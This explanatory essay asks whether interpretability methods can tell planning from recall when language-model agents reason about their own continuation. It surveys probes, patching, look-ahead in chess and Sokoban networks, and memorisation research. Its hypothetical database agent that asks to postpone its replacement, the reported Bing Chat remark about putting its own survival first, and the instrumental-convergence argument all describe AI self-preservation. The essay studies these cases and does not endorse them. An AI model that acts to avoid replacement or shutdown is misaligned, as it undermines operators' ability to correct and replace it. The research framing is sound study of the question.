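# Planning or recall: what interpretability can show when language models reason about their own continuation

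## The question and the background it needs

A large language model is a neural network that continues text. Companies also run these models as agents, meaning that a program gives the model a task and some tools, such as a command line or an email account, and carries out the actions the model writes. Sometimes an agent finds information about its own future, such as an operator's plan to shut it down or replace it, and writes an argument about what should happen instead. Interpretability, the study of what happens inside a network as it produces its output, offers one way to find out where such arguments come from, though how much it can settle is a harder question.

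Suppose an agent is copying a database from one server to another, and the copy will take until 18:00. During the afternoon, an operator puts a notice in the agent's log saying that a newer agent will replace it at 17:00. The agent writes that the copy will be incomplete when the replacement happens, so it should ask for a delay, and it drafts a polite message to the operator. A conscientious human contractor might send the same message, but the agent's reasoning is still an example of *continuation reasoning*, meaning reasoning by a model about whether it will go on running and what follows from that for its goals.

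### Four ways to arrive at the same message

The agent's lines might be *stored text*, meaning that the model is reproducing, with few changes, a very similar passage from its training data, perhaps from a short story or a published log of another agent. In that case the model need not have compared two times of day, because the passage already contained the conclusion.

A *schema* is a looser, more general pattern of argument or story, learned from many texts, with slots that the details of the prompt fill. In *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023) give the example of the AI that turns on people to save itself, as in *2001: A Space Odyssey* and the *Terminator* films. They argue that a model with many such stories in its training data will play the part if the prompt suggests it. They also discuss Bing Chat, Microsoft's search assistant, which reportedly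 told a user in 2023 that it would probably put its own survival above his because it had a duty to serve its users. Much like the database agent's reply, this one describes a threat to the speaker and a duty that the threat would interrupt. The pattern could also come from office emails, in which people often ask to move a deadline because a job will overrun. A database and two clock times fit that pattern easily.

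Training can also leave a *reinforced habit*, a tendency to act in a way that was rewarded often enough to become automatic. If training rewarded the agent for finishing jobs and clearing obstacles along the way, the agent treats the notice as another obstacle and asks the operator for time much as it would ask for disk space. The idea comes from the psychology of learning. *Context, attention, and the switch between habit and goal-direction in behavior*, an article on animal learning, distinguishes actions that an animal performs with a representation of the goal in memory from habits, which are more automatic and don't involve such a representation. It adds that actions can become habits with enough repetition.

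*Outcome planning* is the explanation behind much of the safety concern. In this account, the agent represents the finished copy as something its goal requires and its own running until 18:00 as a condition for finishing, and it chooses the request because that would keep it running until then. An old argument predicts such behaviour from almost any goal-directed system, since a system can achieve very little once it is switched off. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) summarises the argument with the computer scientist Stuart Russell's line that "you can't fetch the coffee if you are dead", and distinguishes the case in which an agent treats staying on as an end in itself. If the database agent is planning, it treats its running as a means, whereas an agent that valued running for its own sake would still want the delay after the copy had finished.

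That old argument is about what would be useful to an agent, which is weak evidence about what any particular network computed. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) raises a related objection to a formal treatment by Turner and colleagues, arguing that knowing what happens under most rearrangements of an agent's values tells us little about how the agent will behave with the values it has.

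More than one of these explanations can apply to the same message. A schema might supply the opening sentence while planning determines whom to ask, and a plan that training has rewarded thousands of times may now run as a habit. The wording is the same in every case. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of interpretability research, points out that two models with identical inputs and outputs may run radically different computations, one relying on robust features and the other on a brittle shortcut. Reading the agent's message more closely will therefore not show how it was produced. The evidence has to come from inside the network, or from how the behaviour changes when the situation does.

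### From tokens to text

A model handles text as *tokens*, which are words, pieces of words and punctuation marks. Given the tokens so far, $w_1, \dots, w_n$, the network computes a probability for every possible next token, $P(w_{n+1} \mid w_1, \dots, w_n)$. A *forward pass* is one run of the network over the text so far. Surrounding software then draws one token according to those probabilities, adds it to the end of the text and runs the network again. This loop produces the agent's whole message to the operator and every command in the copying job.

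Because of the loop, a text can read as though its writer had decided something beforehand when no decision existed. Shanahan and colleagues illustrate this with the game of Twenty Questions. Suppose a user asks a model to think of an object, asks questions about it, and then asks for the answer. The model names an object that fits its earlier replies. If it generates that last reply again, it will sometimes name a different object that fits just as well, which would make no sense if it had chosen one at the start. Similarly, the database agent's message runs smoothly from problem to request, but that does not show whether the model had already planned the request when it began the message. A network may compute something about later words early on, and experiments are needed to find out whether it does.

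Nearly all current language models are *transformers*, a design in which the text passes through a fixed stack of layers. Each token position carries a long list of numbers, a vector, which starts out as a code for the token itself. Each layer then does two things to it:

- *Attention* moves information between positions. At each position it computes a set of weights over the text up to that point, and brings in a blend of what those positions hold.
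- An *MLP*, short for multi-layer perceptron, transforms the numbers at each position separately.

Neither part overwrites the vector. Each adds its result to what is already there, and this running total is the *residual stream*. Barez and colleagues write it as follows, leaving out a rescaling step, with $h_\ell$ for the residual stream after layer $\ell$:

$$h'_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}), \qquad h_\ell = h'_\ell + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell).$$

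Applying this layer after layer gives a plain sum, the initial code plus everything that the attention and MLP parts have contributed:

$$h_\ell = h_0 + \sum_{k=1}^{\ell} \left( \mathrm{Attn}_k(h_{k-1}) + \mathrm{MLP}_k(h'_k) \right).$$

After the last layer, the network converts the vector at the final position into probabilities for the next token. The numbers it computes at each layer and token position are its *activations*. Probes, interventions and attribution graphs, the main tools for tracing a computation, all work on these activations.

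In the database case, attention might carry "17:00" from the notice and "18:00" from a progress report to the position where the agent is writing, and an MLP in a later layer might combine them into something like "too late". This example only illustrates how attention and MLPs could divide the work, and the real computation could be quite different. Because the components' contributions add up, several of them can raise the probability of the same token for different reasons. One might raise the probability of "delay" because a familiar phrase usually continues that way, while another raises it because of the two clock times.

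### Steps inside a pass and steps on the page

Layers run in order, so later ones can build on what earlier ones computed. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) study the phrase "the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "Austin". Reasoning to this answer takes two steps, from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to its capital, and the model must complete both before it outputs the word. A model trained on a similar sentence could skip Texas and answer from memory. Lindsey and colleagues conclude that Haiku used both the two-step route and a shortcut in parallel.

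*Ceiling of a Task* (He, Fan and colleagues, 2026) explains that a longer prompt makes the computation wider but not deeper, because information can travel at most $L$ steps within a forward pass of a network with $L$ layers. Writing adds depth because each token goes back in as input. A model that writes $T$ tokens runs $T$ passes in sequence, and each pass can build on the tokens written before it. *Written reasoning*, also known as chain of thought, is the text a model writes in this way before its answer or action.

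In theory, written reasoning greatly expands the range of problems a transformer can solve. Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems*, proved that transformers of fixed depth, given $T$ steps of written reasoning, can solve any problem that a Boolean circuit of size $T$ can solve. Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, showed that the gain depends on the number of steps allowed. If that number can grow polynomially with the input length, transformers with a suitable form of normalisation can solve exactly the problems solvable in polynomial time.

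Those results concern what some transformer could do. He and colleagues ask what a given trained model can do without the content of its written reasoning. They define the *ceiling* of a task as the best accuracy that any fixed-depth computation can reach on it, and prove that a model cannot exceed that ceiling when its written reasoning is replaced with filler. For some tasks, such as multiplying a long sequence of elements from certain mathematical groups, the ceiling is no better than guessing.

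The database agent's argument is much easier than that. The agent has to compare two times, conclude that the copy will be incomplete, and identify someone who can change the schedule. A single forward pass could plausibly do this, so the activations might already determine the request before the agent writes any reasoning. Alternatively, the written reasoning may contribute to the result, with each pass using the conclusion written before it. The theorems are consistent with both possibilities, and He and colleagues note that none of their results requires written reasoning to be faithful or readable by people. A much longer scheme, with many steps that each depend on the one before, would require written intermediate steps, though perhaps in a form that no operator could follow.

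### What training puts into the network

In *pretraining*, developers show the network a vast amount of text and adjust its parameters, the numbers that determine what each layer computes, so that it gets better at predicting what comes next. Predicting well sometimes requires memory and sometimes calculation. In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) give the example of a worked solution to 347 × 28, which a network can continue correctly only if it has some grasp of the method. To continue a story in which a woman asks a former colleague to recommend her for a job he secretly wants, the network has to model what he wants and what he would do about it.

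Pretraining can supply stored text and schemas, and also some capacity to work out what somebody with a given goal would do next. This makes it harder to distinguish filling in a schema from planning. A model writing the part of a goal-directed character might imitate how such characters usually talk, which is filling in a schema, or it might compute what the goal requires in the situation at hand. Outcome planning requires the model to choose an action because of what the action would achieve.

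Developers then train the network further to make it a useful assistant. In *reinforcement learning*, the model produces responses or whole sequences of actions, a scoring process rates them, and an algorithm adjusts the parameters to make the higher-scoring ones more probable. An agent's score might depend only on whether it finished the task. An agent that finishes out of habit then receives the same reward as one that works out what finishing requires, and training strengthens whichever process the agent used.

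Researchers disagree about how much reinforcement learning adds to what a network learns in pretraining. Some think it mostly draws out abilities the network already had. Marks and colleagues lean towards the idea that a network will reuse the characters it learned to simulate, because that is a simple way to fit the training. They also point out that networks can learn superhuman chess and Go from reinforcement learning alone, so goal-directed behaviour can arise without human examples to imitate. They say it is "very poorly understood" how far either picture holds for language models. Shanahan and colleagues developed the role-play account for models that had not had this later training, and say that its effect on their account is unclear.

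### What hangs on the answer

A script, a habit and a plan lead to different behavior when the situation changes. Psychologists use this to tell habits from goal-directed actions in animals. They let a mouse eat its fill of the food it has been earning with a lever, then measure how much it still presses. *Goal-directed actions and habits in head-fixed mice* explains that an animal acting on its knowledge of what the lever brings will press less, while one acting from habit will keep pressing regardless of the food's current value. Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues (2026), in *The evaluation of devaluation*, warn that a goal-directed action can look like a habit if the experimenter doesn't reduce the outcome's value enough.

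In a variant of the database case, the new agent resumes the copy at the row where the old one stopped, so finishing the copy no longer depends on the old agent's running. If the request for a delay came from outcome planning, with the copy as the goal, it should disappear. A habit of clearing obstacles would probably still produce the request. So would a schema, as long as the scene resembled the familiar story. Stored text should appear only while the wording stays close to its source.

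Another version of the scenario could drop the notice and all talk of replacement, leaving only a line in a budget file that implies the agent's computing allowance runs out at 17:00. Few stories start like that, but an agent capable of outcome planning could still work out the consequence. If the operator turned down its request, it could look for another way to keep running.

The remedies differ too. Marks and colleagues want developers to add stories about admirable AI systems to the training data, because they consider HAL 9000 and the Terminator bad role models. That makes sense if the behaviour comes from a schema. If it comes from a habit of finishing no matter what, the more obvious fix is to change what developers reward. If it comes from outcome planning, developers would also have to ask which goal the agent is pursuing.

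The explanation may matter little to an operator dealing with a single message. Shanahan and colleagues stress that an agent with access to email or a bank account can do real harm even if it is only playing a part. But to predict what the agent will do next week in response to a notice that nobody has tested on it, the operator needs to know which process produced the message.

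## What it means for a language model to plan

Most research on planning in language models concerns the words they will write. For example, researchers ask whether a model that ends a line of verse with "rabbit" had already chosen that word when it began the line. Similarly, the database agent may have chosen to ask for a delay before it wrote any reasons. But a model can choose a word early without predicting what any action would lead to. A definition of planning must distinguish these two abilities to help explain the agent's message.

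### Why predicting a later word is not enough

Some researchers have treated results from *probes* as evidence of planning. Probes are simple classifiers trained to read information from a network's activations. Given the activations at one token, a probe can sometimes predict a token that the model will write several positions later. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) gives two counterexamples, a model that always outputs the same token and a model that outputs 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on. A probe could probably predict many of their future tokens, but neither task requires planning. Probes can also pick up information that a network holds but never uses.

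The database agent could easily produce a false positive of this kind. Suppose all its messages to operators end with "Thank you". A probe on the first word of a message would predict the ending very well, but only because the messages all end the same way.

*Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025) uses a more careful statistic. It compresses the model's computation over the prompt into a short code $Z$ and estimates the mutual information between $Z$ and each later token $Y$, which is the amount by which knowing $Z$ reduces uncertainty about $Y$:

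$$I(Z;Y) = H(Y) - H(Y \mid Z).$$

Here $H$ is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. A model that always outputs the same token scores zero, because there is no uncertainty to reduce. But a model that counts up in twos from a number in the prompt would score highly at every distance, so the measure excludes only one of the counterexamples. On strings from a formal grammar, the computation over the prompt carried information mainly about the next few tokens. On path-finding tasks, the information about later tokens stayed comparatively high. A planner would produce that pattern, but the measure is correlational and can't show that the model used the information.

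### Definitions that require an effect

Hanna and Ameisen define *latent planning* by what a representation causes. After reading $n$ tokens, the model must have a representation of some later token or concept $t$ that meets two conditions:

- *Forward planning*: the representation causes the model to output $t$ at position $n+k$, with $k > 1$.
- *Backward planning*: the representation causes the model to output a context that licenses $t$, meaning one that $t$ fits.

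Their simplest example is the prompt "Someone who handles financial records is". The model has to write "a" or "an" before the noun, and "an" is right only if the noun begins with a vowel sound. If the model represents "accountant" at this point, and that representation causes it to write both "an" and "accountant", the model meets both conditions for planning.

Backward planning is the harder condition to meet. When a model reads "Texas" in "The capital of Texas is Austin", it may already represent Austin, and ablating that representation (removing it from the activations) may stop the model from writing "Austin" later. That would be forward planning. But "is" is easy to predict without representing the capital, so the Austin representation probably doesn't help produce it, and Hanna and Ameisen would not call this planning. The counting model also fails this condition if it gets each number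 from the one before, since it can then write 4 without representing 6.

Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026), in *What's the Plan?*, use the same two names slightly differently. For them, forward planning just means creating an early representation that encodes properties of a later "goal token", and backward planning means using that representation to generate the tokens in between. They call planning *successful* when the representation has a causal role in producing the goal token and the tokens in between make that token more likely. To test the second condition, they take a line that a model wrote to complete a rhyming couplet, remove its last word and the couplet's first line, and let the model finish the line again. If the words left in the line led up to the rhyme, the model should return to the same family of rhymes more often than chance would predict.

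They also distinguish *implicit* planning, in the hidden activations, from *explicit* planning, in the output. If the database agent writes "I should ask for a delay" and then drafts the message, it has planned explicitly, whatever happened in its activations beforehand. Maar and colleagues cite Kambhampati and colleagues, who argue that a system that takes constant time per token can't be doing principled reasoning on its own. They agree that the argument applies to implicit planning, but reply that a model could still do simpler, heuristic planning, much as people plan ahead in speech despite being poor planners in general.

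*Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (Nainani, Watts and colleagues, 2025) turns the idea into a procedure for labelling *features*, which are directions in the activations that tend to represent one recognisable concept. Let $y_n$ be the next token and $y_m$ a later one. A feature has *future-token encoding* if its direction, converted directly into vocabulary scores, puts $y_m$ among the top few tokens. To test for *precursor influence*, the researchers subtract a multiple of that direction at an earlier position and have the model regenerate the text. The feature passes if this changes $y_n$, changes at least one token between $y_n$ and $y_m$, and removes $y_m$ from the output.

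A feature that meets both criteria counts as planning. If it encodes the later token but affects the output only just before that token appears, it counts as *improvisation*. Nainani and colleagues label a case "can't say" if the target word already appears in the prompt or if the subtraction leaves the model writing nonsense. In one programming task, a feature for the word "for" met both criteria, but "for" was also in the prompt, so the model might have been attending to it there. An agent's log would produce many such cases. If the operator's notice ends with "reply here to request a delay", an early representation of "delay" could come from the notice.

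They don't claim that their criteria are complete, and the criteria have at least two gaps. Taken literally, they require a token between $y_n$ and $y_m$, so "an accountant" could not qualify. They also don't establish that the original words led up to the target. A strong enough subtraction might make the model write a different but fluent sentence, and $y_m$ would disappear because the subject had changed. Maar and colleagues' regeneration test is better on this point.

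In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) distinguish information that is present from information that the model uses. A position in the text holds a *planning-compatible representation* if a probe can decode the later word there substantially better than at other positions. It is a *causally active planning site* if patching it redirects the output. Patching replaces the position's activations with those from a run heading for a different rhyme. In most of the models Ma and Rui tested, the end of a poem's first line held the representation, but patching it did not redirect the output. They suggest this happens because the line break attends to the rhyme word and so picks up rhyme information that later computations don't use.

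Only Hanna and Ameisen discuss the Austin case, but applying the other definitions to it brings out how they differ.

| Definition | Effect on the later word | Effect on the words before it | Austin, represented at "Texas" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hanna and Ameisen: latent planning | The representation causes it | It causes a context that licenses the later word | Does not count, because "is" doesn't depend on Austin |
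| Maar and colleagues: successful planning | The representation helps cause it | The model uses the representation to write words that make the later word more likely | Does not count, for the same reason |
| Nainani and colleagues: planning | Subtracting the feature removes it | Subtracting the feature changes the next token and at least one more | Does not count, because "is" stays the same |
| Ma and Rui: causally active planning site | Patching redirects it | No requirement | Would count if patching changed the capital |

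Ma and Rui's definition is useful for finding where a model keeps information it will need later. Hanna and Ameisen's two conditions are the better standard for whether a model plans a word, because a model can store a fact and retrieve it later without adjusting the rest of its output to fit.

### Preparing for later tokens without a target

A network can also prepare for later text without representing any particular later word. In *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?*, Wu, Morris and Levine (2024) distinguish two reasons why activations at one position might help predict later tokens. Under *pre-caching*, the network computes something because it will be useful later, even though it is irrelevant to the next token. Under *breadcrumbs*, the features that best predict the next token also happen to help later.

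Training could produce either. Write $\ell_j$ for the prediction error at position $j$, and $\theta_i$ for the parameters as the network uses them at position $i$. The training signal is then a sum over pairs of positions:

$$\nabla_\theta \ell = \sum_i \sum_{j \ge i} \nabla_{\theta_i} \ell_j .$$

The terms with $j > i$ adjust the network's computation at position $i$ to improve its predictions at later positions. Wu and colleagues train without those terms, which they call *myopic* training, and measure how much worse the resulting model is.

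The first experiment used an artificial task that rewards pre-caching. Each position $n$ holds a random number $x_n$, and the right answer is sometimes $x_n$ and sometimes the sum of $\sin(10x)$ over the previous ten numbers. A small network does best if it computes $\sin(10x_n)$ at position $n$, where the value isn't useful yet, and stores it. When the sum was the right answer 30% of the time, ordinary training reached an error of 0.0030, while myopic training reached 1.03, not much better than the 1.26 from always answering zero.

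The gap was much smaller for natural language. A 124-million-parameter GPT-2 model had a loss of 3.28 with ordinary training and 3.40 with myopic training. A version that could use nothing from earlier positions had a loss of 5.33. Most of the benefit GPT-2 got from earlier positions therefore came from breadcrumbs. Among models of up to 2.8 billion parameters, however, pre-caching was more important in the larger ones.

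Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn (2026), in *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors*, found a larger effect in tiny models trained on children's stories, where myopic training raised the loss from 2.53 to 3.29. They then used Gemma 2, an open model from Google, to compare how much removing each feature changed later predictions with how much it changed the next one. Features that mattered mostly for later predictions contributed less to a simple predictor of future tokens than features that mattered for the next token. They call this strong evidence that looking ahead comes from breadcrumbs rather than implicit planning.

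That conclusion doesn't rule out latent planning as Hanna and Ameisen define it. The "accountant" representation helps predict the next token, "an", so it could be a breadcrumb in Wu and colleagues' terms, but it also meets both conditions for planning a word. Conversely, pre-caching need not involve a plan. A network can compute and store $\sin(10x_n)$ without selecting a later output as a target.

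### From words to outcomes

In this literature, "forward planning" means only that an early representation of a word causes that word to appear later. The term is easy to misread as starting from the present situation and working out what each possible action would lead to. In "backward planning", which sounds like reasoning from a goal to the means of achieving it, the goal is again a word and the means are the words that come before it.

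*Outcome planning* requires a goal, at least two candidate actions, predictions of what those actions would lead to, and a choice that depends on the predictions. In its ideal form, an agent in situation $s$ chooses the action

$$a^* = \arg\max_a \sum_o \hat{P}(o \mid s, a)\, V(o),$$

where $\hat{P}(o \mid s,a)$ is the agent's estimate of how likely outcome $o$ is after action $a$, and $V(o)$ is how well that outcome serves its goal. A network need not carry out this sum, and a rough comparison of two options would do. What matters is that a change in the predicted outcomes, or in how well they serve the goal, can change the choice. A habit runs straight from $s$ to $a$ without either quantity.

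The best evidence for this kind of computation inside a neural network comes from games, where researchers know which future events to look for.

### Looking ahead in chess

*Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) studies the network inside Leela Chess Zero, a leading chess engine. The full engine also searches explicitly through possible moves, but the researchers used the network alone, which has to pick a move in one forward pass. It is a 15-layer transformer that treats each of the 64 squares like a token, so they could examine its activations square by square.

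They began with 900,000 puzzles, each with a single winning first move. To find positions that probably required looking ahead, they discarded the puzzles that a weaker network could solve. They also discarded those that Leela got wrong, which left about 22,500. In one of them, White moves a knight to g6, Black's only reply is to take it with a pawn, and White then moves a rook to h4 for checkmate. A network that looks ahead should need information about h4 to choose the knight move, even though the rook gets there only on White's next turn.

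To test this, Jenner and colleagues made a small change to each position, chosen to strongly affect Leela's choice but hardly affect the weaker network's. They patched activations from the changed position into the run on the original one, a single square and layer at a time. Patching the destination of the third move (counting both players' moves) in layer 10 lowered the log odds of the correct first move by 1.88 on average, enough to reduce a probability of 50% to 13%. The largest effect from any other square in each puzzle, excluding the altered square and the first move's destination, averaged only 0.55.

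Another experiment comes closer to testing for predicted consequences. Some of Leela's attention heads, the separate units within each attention layer, follow the legal moves of one type of piece. The researchers blocked information flowing out of the third move's destination square through the heads for the piece that would land there, but left information about the move itself intact. In the rook example, the network could still represent the rook moving to h4 but would have trouble representing what the rook could do from there. In 60% of the puzzles whose best line ran beyond the third move, this lowered the log odds of the correct move by at least 1.5. Blocking the heads for other pieces had little effect. A probe also identified the third move with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% for a probe on an untrained copy of the network.

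So Leela's first move often depends on information about what a later move would achieve. Jenner and colleagues followed a single line of play and didn't test whether the network compares several. Cruz (2025) addresses that question in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, giving evidence that the network processes several possible sequences of moves and can handle board states up to seven moves ahead. Both abilities vary a great deal with the position.

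*The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) repeats the look-ahead analyses on puzzles whose solutions the network "forgets", and argues that learned priors can override look-ahead when the network chooses a move. If so, researchers have to show separately that a network represents a move's consequence and that its choice depends on that representation. The network's goal is also hard to study in chess. Training fixed what counts as a good move, and none of Jenner and colleagues' interventions changed the goal.

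### Plans in Sokoban

In Sokoban, a player pushes boxes onto targets in a walled grid. The player can't pull boxes, so one careless push can make a level impossible to finish. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) studied a network that had learned the game by reinforcement learning, without a built-in simulator to predict the results of its moves. They say an agent plans if it forms plans, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and uses them to choose its actions. They looked for evidence of all three in the network.

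To look for the plans themselves, the researchers trained probes to predict, for every square, the direction from which the agent would next step onto it and the direction in which the agent would next push a box off it. These probes did far better than probes given only the board. Together, the predictions usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets. When the researchers made the agent stand still for its first five steps, its plans improved over the extra computation.

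The evidence for evaluation is weaker. Bush and colleagues show cases in which the agent seems to replace an obvious but blocked route with a longer one, or reassigns boxes to different targets. Evaluation would produce revisions like these, but the cases are examples, and the researchers describe this part of their evidence as qualitative.

They tested the third requirement by intervening on the agent's activations. They designed two types of level, each with a short route and a long one, and added rotated and reflected copies to reach 200 levels of each type. The agent normally takes the short route. To steer it onto the long one, they added the probe's direction for "never" to the activations for squares on the short route, and the direction for a suitable move to the activations for a square at the start of the long route. An intervention succeeded if the agent solved the level by the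 long route. The table gives success rates for each of the network's three layers, with random directions as the baseline.

| Intervention | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's own route, probe directions | 94.6% | 90.1% | 98.8% |
| Agent's own route, random directions | 33.7% | 29.8% | 27.8% |
| Box's route, probe directions | 56.2% | 72.7% | 80.6% |
| Box's route, random directions | 31.5% | 30.9% | 4.1% |

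The represented routes affect what the agent does over many later steps. But the interventions replaced one plan with another, so they don't show how the agent chose the short route. A direct test of evaluation would keep the candidate routes the same and change the agent's prediction of where one leads, such as whether a box would get stuck. The Sokoban results are good evidence that plans guide action, but the chess results are better evidence that a predicted consequence affects a choice.

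### What the database agent would need

For the agent's request to count as outcome planning, the network would need:

- a goal, such as having the whole database on the new server;
- at least one alternative to the request, such as saving its progress for the newer agent or carrying on without a word;
- predictions that differ between the options, such as an incomplete copy if the replacement happens at 17:00 and a complete one if the operator agrees to wait;
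- a choice that changes when those predictions or the goal change.

An early plan to write "delay" would not establish any of these. Suppose researchers found a feature for "delay" at the start of the message, and suppressing it removed both the word and the polite phrases leading up to it. The model would then meet Hanna and Ameisen's two conditions. But "delay" could still have come from a schema or a reinforced habit, and the model could then plan its wording around "delay" without representing what a delay would do for the copy.

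Conversely, an agent might compare the options, choose to ask for more time and then improvise the sentence word by word. A search for planned words would then find nothing. The agent might also compare the options in its written reasoning, one after another.

An experiment closer to the chess one would leave the agent's information about the 17:00 replacement intact and block only its prediction that the copy will be incomplete. If the agent were just as likely to ask for a delay afterwards, its request would not depend on that prediction. Jenner and colleagues could do this in chess because they could use the squares and the legal moves to work out where to look in the network. An agent's log has no comparable structure, so researchers would first have to find where the network represents an unfinished copy, if it does.

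## What it means for a language model to recall

If the database agent did not plan its request for a delay, the obvious alternative is recall. But "recall" can mean reproducing a passage word for word, retrieving a single fact, filling in a schema or following a reinforced habit. Changing the details in the agent's log would affect each of these processes differently, and each might leave different traces inside the network.

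### Four kinds of recall

Verbatim reproduction has the clearest definition. Carlini, Ippolito and colleagues (2022), in *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models*, call a string $s$ *extractable* from a model $f$ with $k$ tokens of context if there is a string $p$, $k$ tokens long, for which

$$p \,\Vert\, s \in D \quad \text{and} \quad f(p) = s.$$

Here $D$ is the training data, $p \,\Vert\, s$ means $p$ followed by $s$, and $f(p)$ is what the model writes after $p$ when it always takes the most probable next token. A researcher gives the model the words that came before a passage in its training data and checks whether it continues with exactly that passage. By this test, GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, had memorised at least 1% of its training data. Larger models memorised more, and models were more likely to memorise passages they had seen many times. Nasr,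 Carlini and colleagues (2023), in *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models*, call this *discoverable* memorisation and reserve "extractable" for text that someone without the training data can get out of the model with a prompt of their own.

Both definitions require an exact match, so they would miss an agent that reproduced a memorised log but changed the server's name. Changing the prompt can expose this kind of reproduction. Suppose the original log said that the copy would finish at 18:00, and the prompt now says 18:40. An agent reproducing the log from memory might stop following it and write something else, or it might still write "18:00", which would be good evidence of reproduction.

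A retrieved fact usually supplies only part of a message. The agent might recall from a manual that its copying tool has to start again after an interruption, which the log doesn't mention. If the operator switched to a tool that can resume, and the model knew that it could, the request might disappear. Changing the clock times wouldn't change the retrieved fact. Retrieval can also work in only one direction. *Beyond Fixed Directions* (2026), a study of how training affects the representations behind reasoning and recall, cites a finding by Berglund and colleagues that models trained on "A is B" often fail to infer "B is A". So an agent might recall that a tool can't resume when the log names the tool, but leave it out of a list of tools that can't resume.

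A schema tolerates new names, times and even a new language, because these just fill its slots. The result is harder to predict if the copy will now finish at 16:30, half an hour before the replacement. Under a crude schema, in which a machine that faces replacement pleads for time, the agent would still ask for a delay it doesn't need. *Beyond Fixed Directions* also cites work by Dziri and colleagues, who showed that high scores on tasks with several parts can hide pattern matching that fails once the tasks change systematically. A richer schema might include the condition that a worker asks for an extension *if* the job will overrun. To apply that condition, the model has to compare the two times, and the request would disappear at 16:30, just as it would under outcome planning.

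A habit depends on its cue. If training rewarded the agent for requesting more time whenever something might interrupt a job, the agent should make the same request when the log lists network maintenance at 17:00. It should also keep making the request after the operator has cancelled the whole migration, as long as the usual cue is still there. But a notice in an unfamiliar format might not trigger the habit, even though the replacement would still interrupt the copy.

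### Recall is also a computation

All of these processes involve computation, because a network has to compute whatever it outputs. In *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026), Neel Nanda, who leads the language model interpretability team at Google DeepMind, explains how a model completes "Michael Jordan plays the sport of". At the token "Jordan", the network combines the current word with the information that the previous word was "Michael". MLP layers use this combination much like a key in a database to look up stored facts about him, including basketball and Chicago. The network cannot yet determine which of these facts it will need, and it selects basketball only later, when the text reaches "plays the sport of".

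So even simple recall has several steps, with intermediate results and a selection that depends on the question. Researchers could trace those steps from prompt to output and confirm them with interventions, but the recalled fact would still have come from the training data.

Calculation can involve recall too. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, describe a feature for two-digit addition that works like an entry in a lookup table. It activates when both numbers fall within certain ranges, and it promotes the approximate sums for those ranges. Another feature responds to sums that end in 5 and to sums close to 95, and it promotes 95. The network looks up rough answers and then combines them into an exact one.

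Something similar could happen with the agent's two clock times. The model may have learned from thousands of project logs to compare the finishing time with the cut-off and ask for more time if the job will overrun. It could then apply this general rule to a pair of times it has never seen together. In that case, it would have recalled the rule and computed the conclusion. Calling the whole message "recalled" or "reasoned" would hide this, so it is more useful to ask which parts were stored during training and which the model computed from the log.

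### Signatures in activations and weights

Several groups have looked for internal differences between recall and reasoning. Hong and colleagues (2025), in *The Reasoning-Memorization Interplay in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, compared activations on a set of questions $D_R$ that mainly call for reasoning and a set $D_M$ that mainly call for memory. At each layer, they averaged the activations over each set and subtracted one average from the other:

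$$r_\ell = \frac{1}{|D_R|}\sum_{x \in D_R} h_\ell(x) \;-\; \frac{1}{|D_M|}\sum_{x \in D_M} h_\ell(x).$$

In four open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, the direction $r_\ell$ separated the two kinds of question. Steering along it also changed how well the models did on reasoning tasks, so the direction seems to have some causal role.

But the direction may partly reflect the content of the questions. Questions that call for reasoning tend to contain numbers and conditions, and so does the database agent's log. The log might therefore score highly for reasoning even if the agent then copied out a memorised message. Further training may also change the direction. *Beyond Fixed Directions* accepts that a single direction can separate the two kinds of input, but asks whether that direction stays the same after training, which a study of one version of a model can't answer. A direction found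 before an agent's reinforcement learning may therefore not measure the same thing afterwards.

Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025), in *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, looked for a signature in the network's weights instead. *Curvature* describes how sharply the prediction error rises when someone nudges the weights in a given direction. For a trained network and a small nudge $\delta$, the increase is roughly

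$$\Delta \mathcal{L} \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta^{\top} H \delta,$$

where $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the error. A direction that the network uses only to recite one passage matters a great deal for that passage but hardly at all for other text, so its average curvature over a large sample is low. Directions that many kinds of text rely on have high average curvature.

The researchers estimated this average and removed the low-curvature components from some of the MLP weights. In an open OLMo model, recitation of memorised passages fell from nearly 100% to about 3%, while scores on logical reasoning and on answering questions from a supplied passage stayed close to their original levels. Scores on arithmetic and on recalling facts without a passage dropped to between two-thirds and 86% of their original levels.

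The arithmetic result makes it hard to use this method to tell recall from reasoning. Adding two numbers is a computation, but it seems to rely on the same kind of narrowly used weights as reciting a passage. The edit might also fail to remove a common schema. If thousands of stories and emails depend on the schema, its weights would probably have high average curvature, and the edit would leave it in place along with logical reasoning. So if the edit removed the agent's request, the request might have been stored text, or the agent might have lost the ability to compare 17:00 with 18:00. If the request survived, it could still have come from a schema, a habit or a plan.

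### Words a model is poised to say

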